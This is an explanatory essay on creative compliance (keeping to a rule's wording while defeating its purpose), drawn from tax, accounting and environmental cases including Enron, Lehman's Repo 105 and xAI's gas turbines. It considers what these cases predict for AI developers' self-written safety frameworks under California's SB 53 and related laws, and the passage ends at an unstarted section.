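# Creative compliance and AI developers: what research on rule avoidance predicts for self-written safety frameworks

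## What is creative compliance, and which rules do AI developers follow?

Creative compliance means arranging one's affairs to satisfy the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose. Researchers have studied it for decades in tax, accounting and environmental regulation. The companies that build the most powerful AI models have recently become subject to rules that they mostly write themselves. Each publishes a safety framework, a document explaining how it will test its models for severe risks and respond to the results. Since January 2026, a California law has required the largest developers to follow their own frameworks. Research on creative compliance could help predict what might go wrong with this arrangement.

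### Four responses to a rule

In 2001 the Australian Taxation Office's policy was to treat taxpayers gently at first and reserve sanctions for those who kept breaking the law. Doreen McBarnet (2001) pointed out in *When compliance is not the solution but the problem* that this policy offered no good way to deal with people who use the law itself to escape a tax.

She distinguished four responses to a tax bill. Some people pay willingly (committed compliance), and others grumble and pay (capitulative compliance). Others invent expenses or carry undeclared cash out of the country (non-compliance). People with enough money or know-how can use creative compliance, which means having lawyers arrange the legal form of their affairs so that they can claim to fall outside a costly rule or inside a favourable one. For example, employers in the British financial sector owed national insurance, a payroll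 charge, on salaries but not on shares, so they paid part of the salary in shares. Lawmakers extended the charge to commodities traded on a recognised exchange. The employers then switched to fine wine, which was not traded on any recognised exchange and which staff could also turn into cash at once.

The wine and the suitcase both leave the tax authority without the money, but someone who pays in wine can claim that the scheme is "not illegal" or even "perfectly legal". McBarnet pointed out that this is only a claim until a court rules on it. Often it succeeds simply because no one contests it. Even a scheme that fails in court rarely brings the penalties or disgrace of fraud, because the taxpayer applied the law, however badly, rather than ignoring it. McBarnet called this benefit "fraud insurance". The enforcer must also defeat the claim of compliance before imposing sanctions.

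### How to tell it from breach and from ordinary choice

A plain breach is conduct that violates the wording of a rule, whatever the rule's purpose, as with the suitcase of cash. Plain breach and creative compliance can occur together. McBarnet's best example is a group of Australian barristers who owed millions of dollars in unpaid tax and then went bankrupt. Not paying was a plain breach of tax law, but critics suspected that the barristers had arranged their bankruptcies to keep assets within the family, which would be a creative use of bankruptcy law to escape the consequences of the breach.

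People can also pay less tax in ways that lawmakers intended. For example, if a parliament creates tax-free accounts to encourage saving, a saver who reads the rules and opens one is doing what parliament hoped people would do. So neither reading a rule carefully nor gaining from it is enough, on its own, to show creative compliance.

Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, turned these distinctions into a test with three parts. They wanted to predict how firms might work around the European Union's AI Act, and they used the word "avoision", a blend of avoidance and evasion, for what is here called creative compliance. They included a behaviour in their catalogue only if:

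1. it complies with the letter of the law;
2. it nevertheless runs contrary to the law's intent in one way or another;
3. the firm has an economic reason to do it, such as a lower cost of compliance.

In one of Yew and colleagues' historical examples, some seed producers responded to EU regulation of genetically modified crops by using radiation and mutagenic chemicals instead. The resulting crops had similar qualities but did not technically count as genetically modified, so the producers escaped a regulatory burden while keeping to the wording of the rules. It is harder to say whether they defeated the rules' purpose, and Yew and colleagues write only "perhaps". The producers did defeat it if lawmakers were worried about the crops themselves, but not if lawmakers were worried only about one laboratory technique.

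Most disputes about creative compliance concern that second part. A law can also have more than one purpose. According to its opening recitals, the AI Act is meant both to promote innovation and to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. A firm that makes full use of a research exemption may therefore serve the first aim while frustrating the second.

Another limit of the three-part test, when applied to real companies, is that it leaves out motive. Yew and colleagues built it to filter hypothetical strategies, and they acknowledged that little documentation yet existed of firms working around the Act. McBarnet includes motive by describing creative compliance as active legal work, a search through the rules for material to exploit. A firm that finds a gap by accident could therefore pass the three-part test without having done anything creative. The test is still more practical than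 McBarnet's account, because outsiders can usually see a company's wording and conduct but only occasionally its reasons. Evidence of deliberate design, where it exists, strengthens the case that a company is complying creatively.

### What a safety framework contains

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of a safety framework for AI in 2023, and the first company adopted one that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such frameworks, and four more have joined them since. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks published by December 2025, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

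Under most safety frameworks, the company tests a model for dangerous abilities, most commonly the ability to help someone build a biological weapon, carry out cyberattacks, or automate AI research. If the results reach a stated threshold, the company must apply a safeguard, such as stronger security against theft of the model or measures that stop users from accessing the dangerous ability. Many frameworks also commit the company to hold back the model's release if the safeguards are not good enough.

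Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known biological threat, measured against the tools available in 2021. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. People must judge case by case what is meaningful and what is sufficient, so this wording is closer to a principle, or broad duty, than to a precise rule. A precise rule depends on exact definitions or numbers, as the British rule about recognised exchanges did. xAI and Magic, a smaller developer, rely heavily on numerical benchmark scores, while Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds, arguing that the science of measuring these risks is young and needs flexibility.

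Some frameworks also lack parts of this pattern. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, conditions for halting a release in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. All twelve had some provision for accountability and for updating the framework.

The company writes the framework and can rewrite it. Its own staff run most of the tests, and its managers or committees decide whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether a safeguard is adequate. At OpenAI, for example, the internal Safety Advisory Group approves the accounts of how each kind of harm might come about, and the thresholds are based on those accounts. Outside evaluators may take part, but METR describes the frameworks' provisions on oversight as intentions. The public learns of the company's conclusions mostly through the system card, a report published with each model on its abilities,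 tests and safeguards.

### California's SB 53

Until 2026, a company that ignored its own safety framework risked embarrassment and perhaps little else. California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, changed that for the biggest firms. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, says that the commitments in a framework are now legally binding.

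The law's scope depends on two thresholds, listed on the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. A "frontier model" is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is a company that has trained or begun to train such a model and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only these large developers need a framework. The department must recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether the legislature should update the definitions.

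Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* sets out the central duty. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that describes how it approaches ten topics. These include its thresholds, safeguards, use of outside assessors, security and handling of risks from models it uses only internally. The company must review the framework at least once a year and publish any materially changed version, with a justification, within 30 days of the change. The section does not require anyone else to approve the change.

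California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident (AGORA's unofficial copy of the full act, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The incident must also be of a listed type, such as help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the act's narrow scope left those hacks out.

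The law sets the topics a covered company must address but lets the company decide how to address them. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's official analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what companies disclose. Moses (2026) found in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that, as of November 2026, California still had no law setting a substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release.

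According to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. For the smallest company that the duty covers, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. The Assembly committee's analysis records that legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, in response to opponents' concerns.

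SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and about whether a large developer has complied with its framework. The ban does not apply to a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. This exception covers only statements, so a company that sincerely and reasonably announced that it had followed its framework, and was wrong, would owe nothing for the announcement but could still owe a penalty for not following the framework. Where the framework's wording is loose, though, the Attorney General would first have to show that the company had failed to follow it, which is the same obstacle that McBarnet saw facing tax officials.

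The legislature that passed SB 53 declared that it wanted "to create more transparency", and added that collective safety would depend in part on developers taking due care. If those aims are the act's purpose, a framework that covered all ten topics without informing the reader would satisfy the wording but defeat the purpose. Redactions can be harder to judge. The act lets companies redact what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, provided that they describe and justify the redaction and keep the full text for five years. This allows a company to remove a real trade secret but not an awkward test result that it labels as one, though the two published pages may look alike.

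*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends the general approach. Because companies hold much of the expertise, the law relies on them to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies gain the power to check their claims. This is reasonable in a field that changes so fast, but so far the arrangements for verification are less developed than those for trust. The state receives reports of serious incidents and regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and the law protects whistleblowers, but it does not require audits of developers.

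### New York, the European Union and the White House

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The framework duty in the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) is worded almost identically to California's, including the good-faith exception, but the company must describe "in detail" how it handles each topic. The New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026) sets the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The state opened its registration portal for developers on November 10, 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that a proposed second act would add independent audits.

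The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI sets out steps developers can take to comply with the AI Act. Signing is optional. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the safety chapter, while Meta declined and must show by other adequate means that it meets the Act's requirements. The Code regulates content more closely than the state laws do. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers. They must also bring in independent evaluators unless a new model is similarly safe to or safer than an earlier one. Kodama and Chen wrote in January 2026 that the European Commission would start enforcement that August.

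On September 29, 2026, six companies signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary and not legally binding (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the signatories committed to four layers of controls and audits, and the accord leaves room for lawmakers to turn its terms into legislation later.

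## How do firms keep to the wording of tax and accounting rules and defeat their purpose?

McBarnet interviewed lawyers, accountants, regulators and business people about tax avoidance and creative accounting, and concluded that creative compliance, or escaping a rule without openly breaking it, relies on three features of the law: gaps, exemptions and precise rules.

### Gaps and exemptions

A gap is a situation that the law does not address, so a firm can ask where the law says it can't do something. When the British government proposed to charge value added tax (VAT) on domestic fuel, which had been exempt, some institutions, including university residences, avoided the cost by selling their boilers to a separate company. The boilers stayed in the basement. The company bought the fuel, paid the VAT and reclaimed it, as a commercial business may. It then sold the hot water to the residence,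 and there was no VAT on water.

Suppose a student residence's fuel costs £100,000 and the tax is 10%. If the residence buys the fuel itself, it pays £110,000. If it sells its boiler to a company that buys the fuel instead, the company pays £110,000, reclaims the £10,000 tax and can sell the hot water to the residence for £100,000. The boiler still burns the same fuel for the same students, but nobody ends up paying the tax. The residence can defend the arrangement to a tax official by pointing out that no rule forbids selling a boiler.

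Firms can avoid a charge by rearranging their affairs to fit an exemption. British employers avoided national insurance by paying staff in shares. Lawmakers responded with a rule that covered assets traded on a recognised exchange, although their aim was to tax pay. Employers then switched to fine wine, which also had a clear price and which staff could sell at once. If lawmakers had added wine to the list, employers could have looked for another such asset. McBarnet calls this a game of cat and mouse. Some employers in the North Sea oil industry avoided the same charge without any unusual form of pay, by transferring their British staff to overseas agencies.

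Firms can also restructure to qualify for a benefit. Regan (2014), in *Tax Advisors and Conflicted Citizens*, repeats the legal scholar William Simon's example of an American law that reserved subsidised irrigation for farms of fewer than 160 acres, to favour small family farms. A large agricultural company with 1,500 acres could split its land among ten subsidiaries of 150 acres each, and all of them would qualify unless the law allowed officials to count them together. If enough large companies did this, the subsidy could help to wipe out the family farms it was meant to protect.

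### Precise rules and the orphan subsidiary

McBarnet found that creative compliance works particularly well where lawmakers have been most exact, because firms can see from a definition which features to avoid. Her main example is the "orphan subsidiary", which well-known British companies used routinely in the 1980s.

A parent company had to include the profits, losses, assets and debts of its subsidiaries in its own accounts. The purpose was to show investors everything the parent controlled, so that it could not hide a bad investment in a separate company. Under the Companies Act 1985, company B was a subsidiary of company A if either of these was true:

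- A owned more than half of B's equity capital;
- A controlled the composition of B's board of directors.

To fail both tests while keeping control, A could divide B's equity equally between ordinary shares and preference shares. A took the ordinary shares and its bank took the preference shares. Each appointed half of the directors, but A's directors had two votes each and the bank's had one. With a board of four, the result was:

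| | Company A | The bank |
|---|---|---|
| Share of B's equity capital | 50% | 50% |
| Directors appointed | 2 | 2 |
| Votes per director | 2 | 1 |
| Total votes on the board | 4 | 2 |

A owned exactly half of the equity, so it did not own *more than* half. It chose only two of the four directors, so it did not control the composition of the board. Yet it won every vote by four to two. Because B was not legally a subsidiary, A could use it for a risky venture or a takeover financed mostly with debt, and none of the losses or borrowing would appear in the group's accounts. Higher reported profits and lower reported debts could raise A's share price, its managers' performance pay and the amount it could borrow. Parliament widened the definition of a subsidiary in 1989.

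### Enron and the 3% test

The American energy company Enron also wanted to keep debts out of its accounts. In the late 1990s it was making large investments that would earn little in their early years. Borrowing more would have put its credit rating at risk, which its energy trading business depended on, and issuing more shares would have reduced its earnings per share. Enron's managers therefore preferred to hold investments through separate entities whose debts did not appear on Enron's balance sheet. Many were "special purpose entities", companies or partnerships with narrowly limited activities.

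Powers, Troubh and Winokur (2002) examined a group of these deals for Enron's board in *Report of Investigation*. They explained that a company could leave a special purpose entity out of its accounts if an independent owner controlled the entity and invested an amount equal to at least 3% of the entity's assets, and if that money stayed at risk throughout. The 3% came from staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, who considered it the minimum acceptable and held that the right level depended on the facts of each case.

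In 1997 Enron needed a new partner for an investment partnership called JEDI. California's public pension fund was leaving, and unless someone replaced it, Enron would have to add JEDI's debts to its own balance sheet. With Enron's help, an employee named Michael Kopper formed an entity called Chewco to buy the pension fund's interest for $383 million. They looked for outside investors but found none. By December they had put together the following financing:

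- a $240 million loan from Barclays Bank, guaranteed by Enron;
- a $132 million advance from JEDI itself;
- $11.5 million described as equity, which was 3% of the total.

Kopper put about $125,000 into the equity. Barclays supplied the other $11.4 million through "equity loans". The documents resembled loan agreements, but the parties labelled them "certificates" and "funding agreements", and the borrowers paid "yield" instead of interest. The parties designed the documents so that Barclays could treat the money as a loan for its own business and regulatory reasons while Enron treated it as equity in its accounts. According to Powers and colleagues, the practice was not unusual at the time.

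Enron could have argued that this met the 3% test, although Kopper's own contribution hardly counted as outside money. But Barclays also wanted security, so when the deal closed, JEDI wired $6.6 million in cash to reserve accounts that Chewco's owners had pledged to the bank. Barclays could no longer lose that part of its money, which left at most $4.9 million of the equity at risk, or about 1.3% of the total. With so little at risk, Enron's treatment of Chewco plainly breached the 3% test.

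The error stayed in Enron's accounts for four years. In November 2001 Enron announced that it would add Chewco and JEDI to its accounts retroactively, which increased its reported debt for 1997 alone by $711 million. It filed for bankruptcy on December 2. Enron had every reason to get the structure right, yet the parties used one that clearly failed. Powers and colleagues could not establish why, because Kopper and Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, declined to discuss it with them. A company that aims for the exact minimum leaves itself little margin. In this case, $6.6 million of pledged cash was enough to bring hundreds of millions of dollars of debt back onto the balance sheet.

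Other Enron deals are harder to classify. In late 1999 the company sold interests in seven assets to two partnerships run by its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, and bought back five of them after the reporting period had ended. The partnerships made a profit every time, even when the asset seemed to have lost value. Powers and colleagues found some evidence that in three of the deals Enron had agreed beforehand to protect the partnerships from loss. If so, Enron had kept the risk and probably should not have recorded a sale. They also thought some of the repurchases could have more innocent explanations.

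Enron also claimed to have hedged its investments against losses, using entities that it had funded mainly with its own shares. A real hedge passes the risk to an outsider who can pay. These entities would be unable to pay if Enron's shares fell along with its investments, which happened in late 2000 and early 2001. Powers and colleagues believed that such deals had inflated Enron's reported earnings by almost $1 billion over five quarters.

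### Lehman Brothers and Repo 105

The investment bank Lehman Brothers sold securities just before the end of a quarter and bought them back a few days later. It did this on a much larger scale than Enron's asset sales. After Lehman collapsed in September 2008, Valukas reconstructed the practice for the bankruptcy court in *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (2010).

Banks often borrow through a repurchase agreement, or "repo". The bank hands over securities for cash and agrees to return the cash with interest and take the securities back on a set date. Although the securities change hands, this is in effect a loan, and the bank normally records it as one, keeping the securities on its balance sheet and showing the duty to repay as a debt.

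American accounting rules allowed a bank to record a sale of securities only if it had given up control of them. A bank kept control if, among other things, the cash it received would cover "substantially all" of the cost of replacing the securities. The standard-setters wrote that this phrase required judgement, and offered as guidance that arrangements with collateral worth 98% to 102% of the cash typically met the condition, while others typically fell well outside it.

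Lehman therefore handed over at least $105 of bonds for every $100 of cash, or $108 where it used shares. The $100 would buy only about 95% of those bonds, so Lehman reasoned that it no longer had enough cash to replace them. On this reading, it had lost control of the bonds and could record a sale, even though it had agreed to take them back within about seven to ten days. The lenders did not usually ask for the extra collateral. Lehman could have borrowed more cheaply from substantially the same lenders against the same securities in an ordinary repo, with about 2% extra collateral.

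Lehman accepted the worse terms because they improved its leverage ratio, which compares a firm's assets with its equity, the part of its funding that belongs to shareholders. When the ratio is high, a small fall in the value of the assets could wipe out the shareholders' stake. Take a bank with 700 of assets, 675 of debt and 25 of equity. Its leverage is 700 ÷ 25 = 28. If it records a sale of 50 of securities, its total assets stay the same, because it has swapped the securities for cash. But if it uses the cash to repay other debts before the quarter ends, it has 650 of assets, 625 of debt and the same 25 of equity, so its quarterly report shows leverage of 650 ÷ 25 = 26. After the quarter ends, the bank borrows 50 again, takes back the securities and returns to 28.

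Lehman reported "net leverage", which leaves out certain assets and counts only tangible equity, so its figures are lower than those in the example. Valukas compared the published ratios with what they would have been without Repo 105:

| End of quarter | Repo 105 in use | Net leverage reported | Net leverage without Repo 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter 2007 | $38.6 billion | 16.1 | 17.8 |
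| First quarter 2008 | $49.1 billion | 15.4 | 17.3 |
| Second quarter 2008 | $50.4 billion | 12.1 | 13.9 |

The differences, between 1.7 and 1.9, were large by Lehman's own standards. Its staff usually considered an error serious enough to reopen a finished balance sheet if it changed net leverage by 0.1.

From mid-2007, investors and other market observers pressed investment banks to reduce their leverage, and Lehman risked a lower credit rating if it did not. It held a lot of property and loans that it could not sell without large losses. It tried to use assets that were harder to sell in Repo 105 transactions, but could not find willing lenders, so it mostly used securities that were easy to sell. Its published leverage ratio improved, but it still held the assets that worried market observers.

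Valukas found many internal Lehman documents about using Repo 105 to reduce the balance sheet and few, if any, that gave another purpose. Such evidence of motive is often scarce in cases of creative compliance. One manager wrote in May 2008 that "anything that moves is getting 105'd". Lehman also had internal rules meant to keep its use of Repo 105 fairly steady during the month and limit the jump at the end. A former financial controller said that these rules were there to make sure the deals had "a legitimate business purpose". Valukas saw no reason for them except to keep the deals from attracting attention, and Lehman did not follow them anyway. British tax planners had similarly begun to record a business purpose for their schemes in minutes after the judges in the Ramsay tax case remarked on the lack of one.

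It is less obvious where Lehman crossed into plain breach. Unlike Enron, it may have passed the accounting test it designed its deals around, and Valukas deliberately left that question open. He pointed instead to a breach of a separate duty to avoid giving investors a misleading picture. Lehman never disclosed its use of Repo 105 or the tens of billions of dollars it would soon have to repay, and it stated in its accounts that it treated repos as financing, which was untrue of the Repo 105 deals. American courts had already held that accounts can mislead even if they comply with each specific accounting rule. Valukas concluded that there were "colorable" claims against some of Lehman's officers, meaning enough evidence to put before a court. He was an investigator and did not make a finding of liability.

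### Legal opinions and "fraud insurance"

Lehman needed a legal opinion to run Repo 105. To record the deals as sales, it had to show that the securities were legally beyond the reach of its creditors, even if it went bankrupt, and auditors would usually expect a lawyer's opinion on this. Lehman could not find an American law firm that would give one, but the London firm Linklaters gave one under English law, addressed to Lehman's London subsidiary. Lehman's American businesses then transferred their securities to London so that the subsidiary could do the deals for them.

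Lehman's auditor, Ernst & Young, reviewed the bank's accounting policy for Repo 105 but not the Linklaters letter. The firm told Valukas that its review had covered neither the volume of the deals nor their purpose. In June 2008 a Lehman executive told two of the auditors that the bank had moved $50 billion off its balance sheet at the end of the quarter, according to one auditor's notes. The auditors did not tell the board's audit committee. The lawyers had considered whether a transfer was a sale in English law, and the auditors whether a policy fitted an accounting standard, so neither had established that the published accounts gave investors a fair picture. Valukas thought there was enough evidence to support a negligence claim against Ernst & Young.

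Enron's advisers were also closely involved. Andersen charged $5.7 million for advice on the Chewco and Fastow deals, on top of its normal audit fees. The law firm Vinson & Elkins prepared the documents to form Chewco in about 48 hours, and later drew up the letter that provided for the cash reserves. Andersen's chief executive testified that the firm had not known about those reserves when it accepted Chewco's equity.

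Professional advice also strengthens the "fraud insurance" that McBarnet described. Fraud involves deceit, and a taxpayer that obtained a reasoned opinion from a leading lawyer before the deal can say it honestly believed the scheme was lawful.

Companies with orphan subsidiaries had an especially strong argument of this kind. In 1981 a court convicted directors in the Argyll case for including in their group accounts a company that they had not yet fully acquired. The directors had argued that they effectively controlled it and that including it gave a truer picture. The Department of Trade then stated that companies had to keep strictly to the legal definitions. Companies that controlled an orphan subsidiary could therefore claim that the law *required* them to leave it out of their accounts.

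Regan shows that American tax law, as of 2013, made part of this protection explicit. A taxpayer who substantially underpaid owed a penalty of 20% of the shortfall. Outside tax shelters, the taxpayer could avoid the penalty by disclosing a position that had about a 20% chance of succeeding in court, or without disclosing it if the chance was about 40%. The taxpayer could rely in good faith on an adviser's opinion about those odds. An opinion that the taxpayer would probably lose could therefore save $200,000 in penalties on a shortfall of $1 million. The tax authority could audit at most 1% or 2% of returns a year, so it would never examine most of these positions.

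There is a reasonable case for advisers who help clients in this way. As Regan explains, tax law is so complex that people need help to use it, and they are entitled to clear notice of what the state can take from them. A law's purpose may be obscure or contradictory, and some laws exist only because a company's competitors lobbied for them. Lawyers also have no special authority to impose their moral views on a client. The main objection is that this model of the lawyer comes from the courtroom, where an opponent argues back and a judge decides. When a lawyer advises a client in private, nobody challenges a strained reading before the client acts on it.

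Regan does not choose one model for all advisers, because he thinks the right balance depends on the field of law. Americans tolerate a good deal of manoeuvring over tax, but he doubts they would accept it where the harm is more direct. His hypothetical example is a company that discharges emissions based on a reading of environmental law that it knows is 80% likely to be wrong.

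## How do firms do the same with environmental permits and emissions tests?

Pollution is a physical quantity, unlike a debt or a salary, but environmental regulators rarely measure all of it. Depending on the rule, they look at how much a plant could emit, what kind of equipment it runs, or how it performs on a test, and firms have found ways to influence each of these.

### Staying below a size threshold

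In the United States, a company that wants to build a major source of air pollution must first get a permit under the Clean Air Act's New Source Review programme. It generally has to install up-to-date pollution controls and show that the local air will stay within national limits. Smaller sources need only a simpler permit. For many types of plant in areas with clean air, the threshold for a major source is 250 tons a year of a regulated pollutant.

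Officials have to decide before the plant exists, so they use its "potential to emit" rather than its actual emissions. This is the most a source could emit "under its physical and operational design", according to the definition reproduced by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller. Georgia's environmental regulator, EPD, tells companies to assume that a plant runs all 8,760 hours of the year and uses the most polluting fuel or material it could. A company can assume less only if something actually constrains the plant.

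Suppose a boiler emits 60 pounds of nitrogen oxides an hour. Over a full year that is 60 × 8,760 = 525,600 pounds, or about 263 tons, so the boiler needs a full review. But the company can ask for a permit that limits the boiler to 8,300 hours a year. Its potential to emit is then 60 × 8,300 = 498,000 pounds, or 249 tons, and it is legally a minor source. Regulators call it a "synthetic minor" because only the permit keeps it below the threshold.

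Regulators openly allow this, and a company that keeps to the cap emits less than it could have. A synthetic minor permit is therefore usually closer to opening a tax-free savings account than to creative compliance. But the cap in the example removes 460 operating hours, or about 19 days, so a plant that would have closed for that long anyway avoids the controls without giving anything up.

In 1989 the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set out which caps count. It relied on a case against the timber company Louisiana-Pacific, in which the judge accepted limits on operating hours or on the amount of material burned, but not a blanket promise to keep emissions below a number of tons. An inspector can check a log of hours far more easily than a year's emissions. EPA also worried that companies would accept a cap they never meant to keep, so that they could start building without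 a full review and ask for a higher limit later. It told officials to look at evidence such as loan applications and sales forecasts, because a cap was probably a sham if the plant could repay its loans only by running all year.

Splitting a project is more contentious. A plant that is already a major source must go through review again if a change would significantly increase its emissions. Under the current federal rule (eCFR), the company adds up the increases from all the units in a project and compares the total with a threshold, which is 40 tons a year for nitrogen oxides. Two expansions that each add 35 tons a year would need a review if they counted as one project, because the total would be 70 tons, but not if they counted as two.

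Under an interpretation that EPA published in 2009, soon suspended and finally put into effect in 2018, companies should combine projects that are substantially related, technically or economically. EPA presumes that projects three or more years apart are separate. Another rule, evidently for oil and gas sites, counts two sites as adjacent if they are within a quarter of a mile of each other and share equipment, according to J. J. Keller's copy. These numbers make the rules easier to apply, but a company can also use them to work out how long to wait or how far apart to build. It is hard to know how often companies split projects deliberately, because plants also carry out unrelated projects, and from outside a split project looks like two ordinary small ones.

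### "Routine maintenance" at old power stations

When Congress created New Source Review in 1977, it exempted existing plants until their owners modified them. Old plants were expected to eventually close or be rebuilt with modern controls. A modification is a physical or operational change that increases emissions. However, the Code of Federal Regulations (2019) does not count "routine maintenance, repair, and replacement" as a physical change, and that provision does not define "routine".

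This gave the owners of old coal plants a reason to describe large projects as maintenance. In the 1980s the Wisconsin Electric Power Company planned to replace major parts of its Port Washington power station, whose oldest unit dated from 1935. Some of the steam drums, large vessels central to a boiler, had cracked. The renovation would have kept the station running until about 2010, well past its planned retirement. The company argued that the work was routine because it was only replacing old parts with similar new ones.

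EPA disagreed, and in 1990 a federal appeals court upheld its view that the work was not routine. EPA had considered the project's nature, extent, purpose, frequency and cost together. The court noted that nobody had found a comparable renovation at any other American power station. If replacing parts with equivalent ones were always routine, an owner could renew a plant piece by piece and never install modern pollution controls, although Congress wrote the law expecting that old plants would not last forever.

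The industry reasonably countered that every power station replaces worn parts, and that if each replacement might trigger a review costing millions of dollars, owners may put off repairs that would make the plant safer or more efficient. In 2003 EPA tried to settle the matter with a precise rule that let owners treat a replacement as routine if it cost no more than 20% of the value of the whole unit and met certain other conditions. On a unit worth $500 million, that would have covered a $100 million project. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in 2006 because Congress had written that "any physical change" that increased emissions was a modification.

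Carmakers have designed vehicles to fit a less strictly regulated category. Yew and colleagues give the example of a small Chrysler from 2001, designed to count as a light truck so that it faced less burdensome environmental requirements than a passenger car.

### xAI's gas turbines in Memphis and Southaven

The AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, runs data centres in and around Memphis, Tennessee. To get power quickly, it brought in gas turbines on trailers and ran them without air permits. The dispute is about whether the turbines were exempt as temporary, movable equipment. American law requires permits for stationary sources such as power stations, but generally regulates vehicles and movable machinery by setting standards for their engines.

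xAI eventually had 35 turbines at its first site, in Memphis. TechSpot's *EPA shuts down xAI's off-grid turbine loophole at Colossus data center* reports that the company relied on a local rule that let generators run for up to 364 days without a permit. According to the NAACP, a civil rights organisation that opposes the turbines, local leaders argued that the turbines were "nonroad engines", the legal category for movable machinery.

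In January 2026, EPA issued new emission standards for stationary turbines, with a separate category for temporary use (EPA, 2026). The NAACP quotes EPA's explanation that it had historically treated even portable turbines as stationary sources, not as nonroad engines. This explanation badly weakened the local argument. Some permit questions remained open, because the same rule exempted some sources from one kind of operating permit, and emission standards are separate from the review a company needs before it builds.

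The second site is a power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line. In July 2025 the state's environmental regulator told xAI in a letter that its turbines there would be exempt. The regulator considered them mobile because each sat on a trailer, and temporary because each would stay for less than 12 months (Stan, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, 2026). xAI began with 18 turbines that summer and had 57 by June 2026, according to court filings cited in Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026).

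On this reading, the time limit applied to each turbine, not to the plant, so a company could run a power station on one site for years if it replaced each turbine in time. The regulator later relaxed even the limit on single turbines. It had written that the exemption was "contingent" on the two conditions, but on July 30, 2026 it let 13 turbines stay beyond 12 months because their permanent replacements were late (Mississippi Today, *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines*). The state had issued an air permit for the permanent plant in March (Wittenberg, 2026, *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines*).

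The NAACP sued xAI in April 2026 over 27 of the Southaven turbines. *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, the case page of its lawyers at Earthjustice, puts the turbines' potential to emit at more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, nearly seven times the 250-ton threshold in the boiler example. This is the plaintiffs' figure, not a measurement of actual emissions. The NAACP wants the court to stop the turbines, require pollution controls and impose civil penalties. Stan gives the maximum penalty as $124,426 a day for each violation, or about $45 million for one violation that continues for a year.

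xAI argued that it had relied on the regulator's view, and the federal government also tried to end the case. The Justice Department's *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* asked the court to let the government join the suit and then dismiss it. Judge Debra Brown refused on October 19. On October 30 she also refused xAI's own request to dismiss the case. She found that the regulator had "fairly notified" xAI of its position, but that this did not bind the court. Mississippi's air rules adopt federal definitions, and under those definitions the turbines were not mobile sources.

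Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) points out that the ruling rejects the claimed exemption but does not decide whether xAI broke the law. In October the government was also asking a federal appeals court to pause the suit. If xAI loses, its use of the turbines will have been a plain breach from the start, much like Enron's treatment of Chewco. If the exemption had covered the turbines, running a large power plant on trailers would have been a clear case of creative compliance, because people living nearby breathe the same exhaust from trailer-mounted turbines as from fixed ones.

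xAI also had something better than a lawyer's opinion. The official responsible for enforcing the rule had agreed with its interpretation in advance, which makes it much harder to accuse the company of ignoring the law. Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*, a law firm's analysis from before the October rulings, noted that a win for the plaintiffs would confirm that even a state's approval does not necessarily protect a company from private lawsuits. Without the right of private groups to sue, the regulator's letter might well have ended the matter.

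### Cleaner air on monitored days

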